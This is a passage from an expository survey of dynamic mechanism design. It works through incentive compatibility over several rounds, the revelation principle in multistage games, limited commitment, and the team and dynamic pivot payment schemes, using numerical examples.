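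Athey and Segal ensure the condition by assuming that if two paths are identical before round t, their payoffs differ by at most a constant times δᵗ. Pavan, Segal and Toikka cannot use the standard version of the principle because their payments may grow without limit, so they prove their own version by limiting how fast types can grow in expectation relative to the discount factor. *Implementability of Honest Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making with Dynamic Population* (Zhang and Zhu, 2020) extends the test to agents who also choose when to leave. In each round, an agent compares the payoff from reporting truthfully with the payoff from lying once, taking the better of leaving and staying in each case.

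### Two lies that pay together

The principle also requires the designer to check histories in which the agent has already lied. Suppose an agent's type is L in both rounds, and it reports a type in each. Two reports of L pay 0, one report of each type pays −10, and two reports of H pay 5.

| History | Truth from now on | One lie, then truth |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0 | −10 |
| After reporting L | 0 | −10 |
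| After reporting H | −10 | 5 |

A designer who checks only the first two rows, where the agent has been honest so far, finds no profitable lie. Yet reporting H twice gives the agent 5 instead of 0. The last row shows that once she has reported H, a second lie gains her 15. Truth does not even meet the Bayesian grade here, since she can plan both lies from the outset. The first lie looks unprofitable only because the designer assumes that she will report truthfully afterward.

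Requiring truth to be optimal even after a lie can also be too strict. If the payment for two reports of H changes from 5 to −5, honesty becomes the best plan from the outset. It yields 0, while lying twice yields −5 and lying only in the first round yields −10. But an agent who has already lied by reporting H still does better to report H again, so the mechanism fails the one-stage test in the last row. Passing the test shows that truth is optimal, but failing it after a lie does not prove that honest agents would start lying. The designer then has to compare honesty with the best continuation after the lie, which yields −5 here.

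Penta (2009), in *Robust Dynamic Mechanism Design*, studies settings in which an agent who lies in one round has reason to lie again in the next. Suppose a second-round decision depends on the sum of an agent's two signals, which are 0.4 and 0.5, and she has reported 0.6 for the first. Her best second report is 0.3, which brings the reported sum back to the true value of 0.9. Under this strategy, which Penta calls self-correcting, an agent reports truthfully if she has been truthful so far, and otherwise offsets her earlier misreports as far as the permitted reports allow.

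### When honesty after honesty is enough

Pavan, Segal and Toikka identify a large class of settings in which the designer need not check histories after lies. Each agent's type in these settings follows a Markov process, so the probabilities of the next type depend on the current type, and possibly on past decisions, but not on earlier types. An agent's payoff in each round can also depend on the agent's current type but not on their earlier ones.

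Suppose Ann was L last week, reported H and is L now. Compare her with an agent who was H last week, reported it truthfully and is L now. Their records of reports are the same, so the designer will treat them alike. Their current types are also the same, so they value every decision equally and face the same probabilities for the future. They have the same beliefs about the others, since an agent's own type carries no information about anyone else's. If the honest agent does best to report L now, so does Ann, despite her earlier lie.

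The argument works only if the honest counterpart exists, which is guaranteed when every type can follow every other. It fails when the type is fixed. In the double-lie example, the honest counterpart of an agent who has reported H but is L would be someone who was truly H and then became L, and no such person exists. If types could change, that person would lose 10 by reporting honestly and gain 5 by claiming H again. She would therefore lie, and the designer would find the problem by checking only honest histories.

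Pavan, Segal and Toikka's definition requires truth to be optimal at every truthful history, even one with probability zero, so it also covers the missing person. Their result therefore holds more widely, but when types are fixed, their requirement is stricter than Bayesian optimality from the outset.

The Markov condition matters because, if next week's type also depended on last week's true type, the agent who was L and the one who was H would have different expectations about next week, although their records and current types are the same. Pavan, Segal and Toikka note that in such settings, requiring honesty even after lies generally rules out some decision rules that would work if honesty were required only after truthful reports.

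### Reports combined with hidden actions

Agents often do something after reporting that the designer cannot observe. An agent can then gain by both lying and disobeying the designer's recommendation, even if doing only one of them would not be profitable. Suppose a client asks a builder whether a job is easy or hard. If the builder says "easy", the client pays 5 for the finished job and recommends light work, which costs the builder 2. If the builder says "hard", the client pays 10 and recommends heavy work, which costs 8. Light work is enough for an easy job. When the job is easy, a builder who reports honestly and follows the recommendation earns 3. Reporting "hard" and doing heavy work earns 2, and disobeying after an honest report earns at most 0. But reporting "hard" and doing light work earns 8.

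Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, gives a round-by-round test for such cases. The paper has contracts with AI systems in mind, but the result applies to any agent who reports and then acts. Truth and obedience are optimal throughout if and only if three conditions hold at every state, including states that only a deviation can bring about:

- Obedience: after a true report, the recommended action is the agent's best one.
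- Honesty: a true report is at least as good as any false report followed by the best action available after it.
- Promise consistency: the future payoff used in these comparisons is what truth and obedience really bring.

The honesty condition fails for the builder, because it compares 3 with 8 rather than 2. Tian assumes that payoffs in the distant future matter little, and that the current type and public history contain everything relevant about the past. The second assumption is the same kind of condition that lets Pavan, Segal and Toikka ignore earlier true types. If the designer chooses the action directly, there is no obedience condition, and only the inequality for reports remains.

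*A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) defines a corresponding version of the interim grade, called joint perfect Bayesian incentive compatibility. It requires that truthful reports and the prescribed actions together form an equilibrium for some system of beliefs.

### Truth for agents with any beliefs

Every grade weaker than full ex post relies on probabilities. Ann's truthful report to the tent shop is optimal because "likely" means a probability of ¾. If the shop does not know what its customers believe, a customer who calls herself likely to go may be sure she will stay at home, and then she gains by reporting "unlikely".

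A decision rule, with its payments, keeps truth optimal for all possible beliefs, including an agent's beliefs about her own future signals, exactly when it is full ex post incentive compatible. If a lie beats the truth for some sequence of types, an agent who is certain of that sequence will tell the lie. Conversely, if truth is best for every sequence, it is best on average under any probabilities. The equivalence holds whether the designer requires truth to be optimal only from the outset or at every truthful history. *Robust dynamic implementation* (Penta, 2015) states it for perfect Bayesian incentive compatibility.

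This standard is hard to meet when agents learn something new in each round. Their types then have several dimensions, and Penta cites earlier results showing that ex post incentives are rarely possible with such types. One exception is Penta's example in which two people choose the amount of a public good in each of two rounds. Each person's valuation is a function of that person's own signals plus γ times the same function of the other's, so values are private only if γ is 0. Groves-style payments make truth full ex post optimal for any γ of at least 0.

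Even then, the mechanism may have equilibria in which people lie. If Ann expects Ben to overstate his part of the valuation by 1, her best reply is to understate hers by γ. With γ = ½, a possible misreport of 1 by one person justifies a misreport of at most ½ by the other, which justifies at most ¼ in return, and so on down to zero. Penta shows that if γ is less than 1, truthful reports are the only equilibrium outcome under any beliefs. With a larger γ, each person's false report can make the other's a best reply.

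Müller (2018), in *Robust Implementation in Weakly Perfect Bayesian Strategies*, also requires every equilibrium to give the right outcome under all beliefs, and makes no assumption about how agents revise their beliefs after a surprise. The conditions for this again include ex post incentive compatibility, along with a condition that rules out unwanted equilibria. The second condition is weaker than the one Bergemann and Morris found for single-round mechanisms, so several rounds can help eliminate bad equilibria even when they do not make truth easier to support.

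## When nothing is lost by asking for types directly

Over several rounds, a designer could let agents haggle, hint at their types or buy options before they commit themselves. By the revelation principle for several rounds, none of this achieves more than asking for types directly, because any equilibrium outcome of a communication scheme is also an equilibrium outcome of a direct mechanism in which agents report truthfully. The principle covers most settings in this literature, but its premises are easier to violate than in a single round.

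### Acting for the agents, round by round

The proof extends the single-round argument, in which the designer sends each agent's message for her. Suppose a shop with tents in stock charges 20 in May for the right to buy a tent for 30 in June. A tent is again worth 60 to Ann if she goes on her trip, and in May she knows only whether her probability of going is ¾ or ¼. If it is ¾, the right is worth ¾ × 30 = 22.50 to her and she buys it. If it is ¼, the right is worth ¼ × 30 = 7.50 and she does not.

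In the direct version, the shop asks Ann in May whether she is likely to go and charges her 20 if she reports "likely". In June it asks whether she is going. If she says yes and reported "likely" in May, she gets a tent and pays 30. A traveller who is unlikely to go but reports "likely" loses 12.50 on average, as she would by buying the right. Any combination of lies in May and June gives her a result she could already have had at the counter.

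With several agents, the designer acts for each of them in this way and also records the replies they would have received, since their later messages may depend on those replies. If agents take hidden actions, each reports her latest action along with her new type, and a mediator acting for the designer privately recommends her next action. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, call an equilibrium canonical if everyone who has been honest so far reports honestly and follows the recommendations.

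One way to explain the proof is to give each agent a personal mediator who sends messages on her instructions. She has no reason to lie to a mediator she controls. If the designer then takes over the mediators and fixes their instructions at the equilibrium ones, each agent has fewer ways to deviate than before, so honesty remains optimal.

The argument assumes that the designer commits to the rules for every round. Otherwise the designer could use in June what Ann revealed in May. It also assumes that the designer keeps reports confidential. In the car example, Ann gains from claiming H again only if she has learned that Ben's first report was H, so a direct mechanism that published reports could destroy incentives that the old scheme provided.

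Recommendations need the same protection. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, review a game by Robert Aumann in which one player picks a row and the other a column:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

A mediator picks top-left, top-right or bottom-left with equal probability and tells each player only their own part. Both players do best to obey, and each expects 5, compared with at most 14/3 in a Nash equilibrium without the mediator. But if the row player learned that the mediator had picked top-right, she would choose the middle row and get 3 instead of 2.

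The remaining premise is that the equilibrium survives the translation into a direct mechanism, and this depends on which equilibrium concept the researcher uses.

### What Forges and Myerson showed

*An approach to communication equilibria* (Forges 1986) established the principle for Nash equilibrium in games with several rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky build on the result, but they consider Forges's proof convincing but informal and supply a formal one. Like the Bayesian grade, Nash equilibrium puts no condition on what players do after histories that the equilibrium never reaches, so it allows threats that nobody would carry out.

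Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, dealt with such threats by defining a sequential communication equilibrium, in which no agent could ever expect to gain by a false report or by disobedience, even after an event of probability zero. Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after such an event, so Myerson used a conditional probability system, which assigns beliefs after every possible event. He showed that the outcomes meeting this standard are those of honest and obedient Nash equilibria in which nobody ever takes a codominated action. An action is codominated if no belief could justify it, given the agent's own information and the assumption that the others will avoid codominated actions in future.

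Myerson defined his equilibrium for direct communication and argued only informally that other schemes could not achieve more. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that later authors commonly cited him and then studied direct mechanisms without quite claiming that this involved no loss, and they give the paper by Pavan, Segal and Toikka as a representative example.

### The free pass

Many economists prefer sequential equilibrium, a concept that David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. Every strategy must be optimal after every history, and beliefs must be the limit of what Bayes' rule gives when everyone makes independent mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the revelation principle fails for this concept. Their example has two players, here Ann and Ben, and three rounds:

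1. Ann chooses A, B or C.
2. Ann privately sees a signal, n or p, with equal chances. The mediator then chooses A or B.
3. The mediator and Ben learn whether the mediator's choice differs from Ann's. Ben then punishes Ann (P) or does not (N).

Ann gains 1 if the choices differ, loses 1 if Ben punishes her, and loses 3 if she plays C. She gets at most −2 from C and at least −1 from A or B, so C is dominated. Ben loses 1 by punishing, or nothing if Ann saw p and played C, so he is willing to punish only if he is certain that she saw p and played C.

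The aim is for Ann and the mediator to make the same choice, A or B with equal probability, without punishment. A simple direct mechanism seems to achieve this. The mediator tosses a coin, recommends the result to Ann, makes the same choice, and tells Ben to punish if the choices differ. Ann gets 0 if she obeys and 1 − 1 = 0 if she switches. This is a Nash equilibrium, since Ben never has to punish. It is a sequential equilibrium only if Ben would be certain of C and p after a mismatch and a recommendation to punish.

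If the agents are honest and obedient, Ben cannot be certain. Ann would never obey a recommendation to play C, so the mediator cannot recommend it, even by mistake. She can therefore play C only through her own mistake, after a recommendation of A or B. When she then reports her action and signal, she wants to minimise the risk of punishment. Her signal does not affect her payoff, so if one signal led to punishment less often, she would report that signal whatever she had seen. She therefore reports honestly only if both signals lead to punishment with the same probability. When Ben is told to punish, he must then consider p no more likely than n, so he assigns probability at most ½ to C and p together. Punishing would lower his expected payoff by at least ½, so he refuses. Without the threat of punishment, Ann can choose between A and B at random and expect a payoff of ½.

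Sugaya and Wolitzky restore the threat by adding one more message to the first round, a "free pass". Ann knows that after this message the mediator will almost certainly disregard her later reports and recommend no punishment. The mediator sends it only by mistake, with probability 1/k, where k grows without limit. After receiving it, Ann chooses A or B at random but plays C by mistake with probability 1/k. She loses nothing by reporting this honestly. If she reports C and p, the mediator mistakenly recommends punishment with probability 1/k. After an ordinary recommendation, Ann makes each mistake with probability only 1/k⁴.

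Suppose Ben sees a mismatch and a recommendation to punish. The sequence that starts with a free pass has probability 1/(2k³), because Ann sees p half the time. An ordinary mistake by Ann has probability about 2/k⁴, because there are two wrong actions. The free pass is therefore about k/4 times as likely to be the explanation, or 250 times when k is 1,000. As k goes to infinity, Ben becomes certain that Ann played C and saw p, and is willing to punish her.

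The translation into a direct mechanism fails when the designer passes on only the recommended action from a message. A free pass lets Ann choose A or B and also assures her that her later reports will not count against her, but a plain recommendation of A or B gives no such assurance. Without it, Ann loses her reason to report a mistake honestly, and Ben loses the belief that makes his threat credible. The visible behaviour in equilibrium is the same in both cases, because the mediator sends a free pass only if someone errs.

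In this example, the mediator could use a recommendation of C as the free pass, since Ann would not take it literally. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore extend the example so that the mediator must sometimes genuinely recommend C. In the extended game, no sequential equilibrium with direct communication produces the desired outcome, even if agents may lie and disobey.

### What survives for sequential equilibrium

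Researchers can still calculate the achievable outcomes by studying direct mechanisms. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that some communication scheme supports an outcome in sequential equilibrium exactly when a canonical Nash equilibrium without codominated actions produces it. Myerson's test therefore also applies to sequential equilibrium, the stricter concept. Ben's punishment passes because it would be optimal if he were certain of C and p. To implement such an outcome, the mediator may need one extra message per agent per round, which it never sends in equilibrium.

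The principle holds without an extra message for a weaker concept, conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This concept requires all beliefs to come from one common system of conditional probabilities, but mistakes need not be independent. Ben may believe that the mediator wrongly tells him to punish exactly when Ann has played C and seen p, even though the mediator cannot know this.

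These results also depend on a mediator who can make mistakes. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* rules out such mistakes, so an agent who receives an unexpected message must conclude that another agent has deviated. In that case, type reports and recommendations are again not enough. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) uses a mediator to represent additional signals that players might receive in the actual game. In that setting, a player could not sensibly attribute a surprising signal to a mediator's mistake, which is partly why the paper avoids sequential equilibrium.

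### When agents only report

The free-pass example depends on an agent whom the mediator must persuade to punish. If agents only report and the designer makes every decision, the difficulty disappears. The shared-car example is a finite game of this kind. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in all such games, every Nash equilibrium outcome is also the outcome of a canonical sequential equilibrium. Since perfect Bayesian equilibrium is stricter than Nash and looser than sequential equilibrium, all three give the same outcomes.

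The equality applies only to outcomes, so the grades of incentive compatibility still differ. If a mechanism is only Bayesian incentive compatible, the designer may have to change its rules for histories of probability zero to get the same outcome in a sequential equilibrium.

This result justifies the usual practice of citing Myerson and studying direct mechanisms, but it covers only finitely many types and rounds. Much of the literature, including the paper by Pavan, Segal and Toikka, assumes a continuum of types. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that the revelation principle for conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends to infinite games under suitable technical conditions.

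Nash and sequential equilibrium also give the same outcomes, and the principle holds, in three other cases:

- There is only one agent.
- No agent can ever be certain that another has deviated. Every surprise then follows from the agent's own deviation, and changing what she does afterwards does not affect the others' incentives.
- Each agent acts once, and her payoff depends only on her own action and an unknown state of the world, as when drivers each try one of several routes and do not slow one another down.

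The revelation principle still holds in games with hidden actions but no private information that matters for later payoffs, such as a finitely repeated game with known payoffs. However, some Nash outcomes of these games are not sequential equilibrium outcomes.

In 1988, Robert Townsend proposed a richer kind of direct mechanism in which agents report their whole history again in each round, so they can admit earlier lies. Sugaya and Wolitzky's results imply that these repeated reports do not enlarge the set of achievable outcomes.

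### When hidden actions produce the information

An agent's hidden action can affect what she later has to report, as when a builder digs deeper and learns more about the site. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* proves a revelation principle for such settings. In the direct mechanism, agents report their complete private histories in each round, including past signals and actions. A truthful direct mechanism can implement a plan of actions in joint perfect Bayesian equilibrium if and only if some scheme can.

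The theorem assumes that agents' beliefs are the same in the direct mechanism as in the old one. At matching histories, any plan of lies and disobedience must give every later event the same probability in both mechanisms, even after surprises. The paper derives this from more basic conditions, including that the environment follows a Markov process and that every deviation in the direct mechanism corresponds to one plan of messages in the old one. Matching the recommended decisions is not enough, because agents may act differently and so learn different things.

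The free-pass example shows why a researcher has to check such an assumption. A researcher who asks only for current types should also be careful with negative results, because a plan that fails under those reports might succeed if agents reported their full histories.

### When agents move one after another

Agents can also reveal a fixed type gradually within a single round, as in an open auction. In *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, Xiong (2024) finds that letting agents move in turn achieves nothing that simultaneous reports cannot under equilibrium concepts that Xiong calls additive, including weak dominance and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. With perfect Bayesian equilibrium, if following her true type is best for an agent after everything she might observe, it is also best on average before she observes anything.

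That averaging argument fails for obvious dominance, which requires the worst result of honesty to be at least as good as the best result of a lie. Xiong's test for such concepts tracks which types the agents' moves have already separated. If an agent of one type would gain at some point by posing as another, the procedure must not separate those two types then. A decision rule can be implemented only if the agents can keep separating types under this restriction until every type is distinguished from the others.

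### A designer who cannot promise

Suppose a landlord lets a flat for two months to a tenant who values each month at either 10 or 6. The two values are equally likely, and the tenant's value is the same in both months. A landlord who can commit to both rents in advance charges 6 a month and collects 12. If the landlord instead sets the second month's rent when that month begins, a tenant who truthfully reported 10 will pay 10 for it. She would pay 6 if she had reported 6, so she will report truthfully only if doing so makes her at least 4 better off in the first month.

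If the landlord rents to both types in the first month, a tenant who reports 10 must get a discount of 4. But then a tenant with value 6 would claim 10, take the discount and leave. Truthful reports are possible only if the landlord refuses to rent in the first month to anyone who reports 6. The landlord then collects 6 and then 10 from a tenant with value 10, but only 6 in total from a tenant with value 6, for an average of 11.

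The landlord does better by not learning the type. If the probability of a value of 10 stays at ½, a second-month rent of 6 brings in 6 for certain, while a rent of 10 brings in 5 on average. So the landlord charges 6 in both months and collects 12 again.

*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) uses this idea to replace the revelation principle when the designer can commit to the rules of the current round but not to those of later rounds. The agent reports her type to the mechanism, and the designer does not see the report. The mechanism outputs a belief about the type, and the decision depends on the report only through that belief. Doval and Skreta prove that these mechanisms can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of the game in which the designer may offer any mechanism in each round. When they do, the agent always participates and reports truthfully, and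 the output is the belief the designer should hold after seeing it.

The designer therefore chooses how much to learn, subject to four constraints:

- The agent must be willing to take part.
- She must be willing to report truthfully.
- The possible beliefs must average to the initial one. An initial probability of ½ can become 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chances, but it cannot always rise.
- Whatever the designer offers in later rounds must be optimal given the belief at that point.

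Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz studied the problem in 2001 with mechanisms whose output let the designer work out the agent's message. They found that a designer who considers only truthful equilibria may miss better outcomes. Hiding the report from the designer restores truthfulness. Doval and Skreta extend this result to types that follow a Markov process, with the agent reporting her current type in each round. They also apply it to a seller who has two periods to sell one durable good. Rationing can earn this seller strictly more than posted prices, in contrast to Skreta's 2006 result, which covered only the kind of mechanism Bester and Strausz studied.

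## Payments that make truthful reports optimal in every round

When the designer wants efficient decisions, meaning those that maximise the expected discounted total of all agents' values, two extensions of Groves payments make truthful reporting optimal in every round. The team mechanism pays each agent the total value the others get. The dynamic pivot mechanism charges each agent for the value that the others lose, now and later, because of her presence.

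### The team mechanism

In every round of what Athey and Segal call the team mechanism, the designer makes the efficient decision for the reported types. The designer also pays each agent the sum of the other agents' values for that decision, calculated from their reports.

In the shared-car example, the rule for who gets the car is efficient. Suppose Ann is L and Ben is H in the first week, and neither discounts the second week. If Ann reports truthfully, Ben gets the car and she receives a payment of 12. Each is then H with probability ¼ in the second week, so the car is worth 9.75 on average to whoever gets it. Ann gets that value either by using the car or as a payment, so she expects 21.75 in total. If she claims H instead, she gets the car, which is worth 8 to her, and no payment. Ben is then more likely to be H the next week, which raises the second week's value to 11.25, but her total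 is only 19.25.

The general proof compares truthful reporting with every other reporting plan. Suppose everyone except Ann reports truthfully and Ann follows any plan.

1. In each round, Ann receives the others' values as calculated from their reports. The others are truthful and values are private, so these are their true values for the decision, whatever Ann has reported.
2. Ann's payoff, including her own value, is therefore the true total value of all the decisions.
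3. Her plan and the designer's rule together turn true types into decisions, using only what agents know by each round. The designer could have applied that combined rule directly to the true types. An efficient rule has the highest expected total of all such rules, so no plan gives Ann more than the efficient rule would.
4. If Ann is truthful, the decisions are exactly those of the efficient rule.

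The proof needs private values in step 1 and efficiency in step 3. If the rule favoured Ben at the expense of total value, Ann would lie to correct it. Because the proof covers whole plans, it also rules out gains from lies that depend on earlier events and from pairs of lies that are profitable only together. Truth remains optimal even if Ann sees the others' current reports before sending her own, because the efficient rule already uses that information. The types need not be independent.

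Athey and Segal point out that the designer can run the mechanism by asking agents what payoffs they received and giving each the sum of the others' answers. The designer then needs only the information required to make the decisions. The drawback is that, with n agents, the designer pays out n − 1 times the total value, which for the shared car is 8 or 12 every week.

### The dynamic pivot mechanism

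Bergemann and Välimäki keep these incentives but take back from each agent an amount that her reports cannot influence. Let θ be the list of current types. W(θ) is the highest expected total value that all agents can achieve from now on, and W₋ᵢ(θ) is the highest that the others could achieve without agent i. The difference is agent i's marginal contribution:

Mᵢ(θ) = W(θ) − W₋ᵢ(θ)

The aim is for agent i's payoff from each round onwards to equal Mᵢ. In the current round she should therefore get only the part that the next round will not bring. This part is her flow marginal contribution, where θ′ stands for the next round's types:

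mᵢ(θ) = Mᵢ(θ) − δE[Mᵢ(θ′)]

She already gets her value vᵢ from the decision, so she has to pay vᵢ − mᵢ. Let x\* be the efficient decision and x\*₋ᵢ the decision that would be efficient without her. Substituting the definitions gives

pᵢ = Σ [vⱼ(x\*₋ᵢ, θⱼ) − vⱼ(x\*, θⱼ)] + δ{E[W₋ᵢ(θ′) | x\*₋ᵢ] − E[W₋ᵢ(θ′) | x\*]}

where the sum runs over everyone except i. The sum is the ordinary pivot payment for one round. The extra term measures how the change in today's decision affects what the others can achieve later. It can be positive, if the agent's presence leaves the others worse placed for the future, or negative.

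By the one-stage deviation principle, it is enough to check a single lie followed by the truth. Suppose agent i's false report leads to a decision x. The parts of the payment that involve x\*₋ᵢ add up to W₋ᵢ(θ), which depends only on the others' types. From the next round on, she gets W(θ′) − W₋ᵢ(θ′). The terms in W₋ᵢ(θ′) cancel against those in her payment, so her payoff from the lie is

Σ vⱼ(x, θⱼ) + δE[W(θ′) | x] − W₋ᵢ(θ)

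where the sum now includes agent i. Her report can affect only the first two terms. Together they are the total value of choosing x today and deciding efficiently afterwards, which is highest at the efficient decision, and the truth leads to that decision.

The cancellation relies on independent types. If agent i's true type affected the others' future types, the designer would predict those types from her false report, while she would predict them from her true type. The team mechanism has no term to cancel, so it does not need this assumption. *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (2020) places both mechanisms in one family, where an agent's payoff is W(θ) minus an amount that depends only on the others' types. That amount is zero in the team mechanism and W₋ᵢ(θ) in the pivot mechanism.

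The pivot payments also make every agent willing to stay in the mechanism after any history. The designer need not make long-term promises, because the efficient plan for later rounds is still efficient when those rounds arrive. In contrast, the landlord in the previous section, who wanted revenue, had a reason to go back on an earlier plan.

### An object worth waiting for

Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate the payments with a seller who can allocate one object once, in any round. Suppose Ann's value for the object is always 0.5. Ben's value is either 1 or 0, and he will learn which next round. Today he privately knows that the chance of 1 is 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9.

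Allocating the object now yields an expected value of 0.5, whoever gets it. If the seller waits, Ben gets it if his value is 1 and Ann gets it otherwise, which yields 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5) = 0.675, so waiting is efficient. With only one of the bidders, the seller would allocate the object immediately, for an expected value of 0.5. Each bidder's marginal contribution is therefore 0.675 − 0.5 = 0.175.

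The first part of Ann's payment is 0.5, because without her Ben would get the object today. Waiting leaves the object available to him next round, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 today, so she pays the difference of 0.05. Ben pays 0.05 by the same calculation. Each pays for delaying the other, even though neither gets the object in this round.

The next round works like a second-price auction. If Ben's value is 1, he gets the object and pays 0.5, and if it is 0, Ann gets it for nothing. Each bidder thus has an even chance of gaining 0.5, which is worth 0.225 today. After the delay charge, each expects a net gain of 0.175, which equals the bidder's marginal contribution.

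### Why repeating the one-round payment fails

Suppose the seller drops the delay charge and applies the second-price rule in each round, so that nobody pays until someone gets the object. Let Ann's value now be 0.9. Selling to her immediately is efficient, because waiting would yield only 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9) = 0.855. If she reports truthfully, she pays 0.5 and gains 0.4.

If she reports 0.8 instead, waiting appears to be efficient, since it yields 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8) = 0.81, more than the 0.8 from selling now. She then has an even chance of getting the object for nothing next round, which is worth 0.9 × ½ × 0.9 = 0.405 to her. So she lies, and the seller waits when he should sell. With the delay charge of 0.05, lying is worth only 0.355 to her, and truthful reporting is optimal again.

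Charging only the first part of the dynamic formula would create the opposite problem. In the original example, Ann's value is 0.5. If she reported it truthfully, she would pay 0.5 for the delay and lose 0.275 on average. If she claimed 0.9 instead, she could buy the object at once for 0.5 and break even.

In a supplement to their 2010 paper, Bergemann and Välimäki show that a repeated ascending auction can also allocate inefficiently. Suppose Ann could use a facility in every round, with a value of 10 each time, while Ben has a single task worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is efficient for Ann always to have the facility. In an auction, Ben would bid up to 6 every round, leaving Ann a profit of 4 per round, or 40 in total after discounting. If she lets him win the first round, he finishes his task and leaves, and she then has the facility for free, which gives her a total of 90.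 Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, she pays only 0.6 per round, the value lost by delaying Ben's task by one round. Her total is then 94 if she always takes the facility, so she has no reason to let Ben win.

The dynamic pivot mechanism resembles a second-price auction when bidders compete each round to lease a licence and only the current holder learns more about what it is worth to them. The efficient holder may not be the bidder with the highest expected value today, because letting someone try the licence also produces information. The winner pays (1 − δ)W₋ᵢ and the losers pay nothing. With two bidders, the payment equals the loser's expected value, as in a second-price auction. With more bidders, the payment is higher than any loser's expected value, because the others could have switched the licence among themselves as they learned.

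An agent cares only about the discounted total of her payments, so the designer could collect them later with interest. Bergemann and Välimäki rule this out with a condition called efficient exit, under which an agent who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything. If agents' possible preferences are diverse enough, the dynamic pivot mechanism is then the only efficient mechanism in which truthful reporting and participation are optimal whatever the agents' current types. If a designer charged less today and more later, an agent who cared only about today's decision could get it at the reduced price and exit before the rest was due.

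### Limits of these mechanisms

In both mechanisms, truthful reporting is periodic ex post optimal but not dominant. The proofs assume that the others report truthfully in later rounds. Suppose Ann's value is 0.9 and she knows that Ben will claim a value of 0 next round, whatever he learns. If she reports 0.8 today, she pays 0.05 for the delay and then gets the object for free, for a payoff of 0.76 instead of the 0.40 she would get by reporting truthfully. *The Strategic LQG System* (2018) describes making truth dominant over time as an open problem for agents whose types follow general random processes.

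As with the tent order, Ann may regret an honest report. If her value is 0.5 and Ben's turns out to be 1, she has paid 0.05 for nothing.

The designer must also know how types change. In the car example, suppose Ann and Ben are both H in the first week. If Ann gets the car, Ben loses 12 this week, but the probability that he is H next week rises from ¼ to ¾. Next week's car is then worth 11 to him on average instead of 9, so Ann's dynamic pivot payment is 12 − 2 = 10. A designer who thought using the car had no effect on types would charge her 12.

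At that price Ann would lie. With pivot payments she can gain in the second week only if she is H and Ben is L, when she pays 8 for a car worth 12. The chance of this is 1/16 if she had the car in the first week and 9/16 if Ben did. Her expected gain over both weeks would be 0.25 if she truthfully reported H in the first week and 2.25 if she claimed L. At the correct price of 10, both reports give her 2.25. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) studies designers who start without this knowledge and have to learn it.

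The payments also need not balance. In Bergemann and Välimäki's 2010 model, the pivot payments are never negative, because x\*₋ᵢ is by definition the best plan for the others, so the designer keeps any money the agents pay. This assumes that the others could make the same decisions without the agent. Suppose instead that the agent is a seller and trade is impossible without her. If the buyer values the good at 10 and it costs her 4 to supply, the buyer pays 4 and she receives 10, so the designer loses 6.

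### When one agent's value depends on another's type

Both mechanisms assume private values. *Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations* (Liu, 2018) adapts an earlier example in which two firms want to drill for oil in an area that holds either 4 or 6 units, and only firm A knows which.

| Oil in the area | Worth to firm A | Worth to firm B | Efficient owner |
|---|---|---|---|
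| 4 units | 7 | 6 | A |
| 6 units | 11 | 12 | B |

If firm A reports 6, the team mechanism gives the licence to firm B and pays firm A 12, which is what the licence would be worth to firm B if the report were true. If there are really 4 units, the licence is worth only 6 to firm B, but the designer calculates its value from firm A's report, so firm A gets 12 by lying and 7 by telling the truth. Step 1 of the proof fails because a lie now changes the payment directly, as well as through the decision.

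No other payment works if the auction takes place only once. Let P be the extra amount that firm A pays when it reports 4 rather than 6. Firm A reports truthfully with 4 units in the ground only if 7 − P ≥ 0, and with 6 units only if 0 ≥ 11 − P, so P would have to be at most 7 and at least 11. Liu cites broader results by Dasgupta and Maskin and by Jehiel and Moldovanu, which show that efficient decisions are generally incompatible even with Bayesian incentives when agents' information is independent and has several dimensions.

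A second auction gives the designer another source of information. Suppose the government later sells the licence for a neighbouring area. This area holds the same amount of oil as the first with probability ¾, and only firm B surveys it. Firm B gets this licence for 11 if it reports 6 units, and firm A gets it for nothing if firm B reports 4. Firm B reports truthfully, since it gains 1 by buying the licence when there are 6 units and would lose 5 by buying it when there are 4.

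Liu makes firm A's payment for having given up the first licence depend on firm B's report about the second area. Firm A receives 4.5 if firm B reports 4 units and 14.5 if firm B reports 6. If the first area holds 6 units, firm A expects ¼ × 4.5 + ¾ × 14.5 = 12 if it reports truthfully and 11 if it lies. If the first area holds 4 units, firm A gets 7 if it reports truthfully and expects ¾ × 4.5 + ¼ × 14.5 = 7 if it lies. Truthful reporting is therefore optimal in both cases, though in the second case lying is equally good.

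Payments of 3 and 15 would break the tie. Firm A would then expect 6 for giving up a licence over 4 units and 12 for one over 6 units. These are the licence's true values to firm B, so firm A would again receive the team payment on average. Firm A could not inflate that payment, because the amount depends on what firm B reports.

The method requires that an agent's type today help to predict the others' types tomorrow. Specifically, for each of the agent's types, the probabilities of the others' next types must not be a weighted average of those for the agent's other types. Under this condition and a bound on payoffs, Liu proves that an efficient, periodic ex post incentive compatible mechanism exists when there is no last round. With a last round, no later reports are available for setting its payments, so ordinary one-round payments must make truthful reports optimal under the efficient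 decision. If they cannot, the designer can make a fixed decision in the last round and still make efficient decisions in all earlier rounds.

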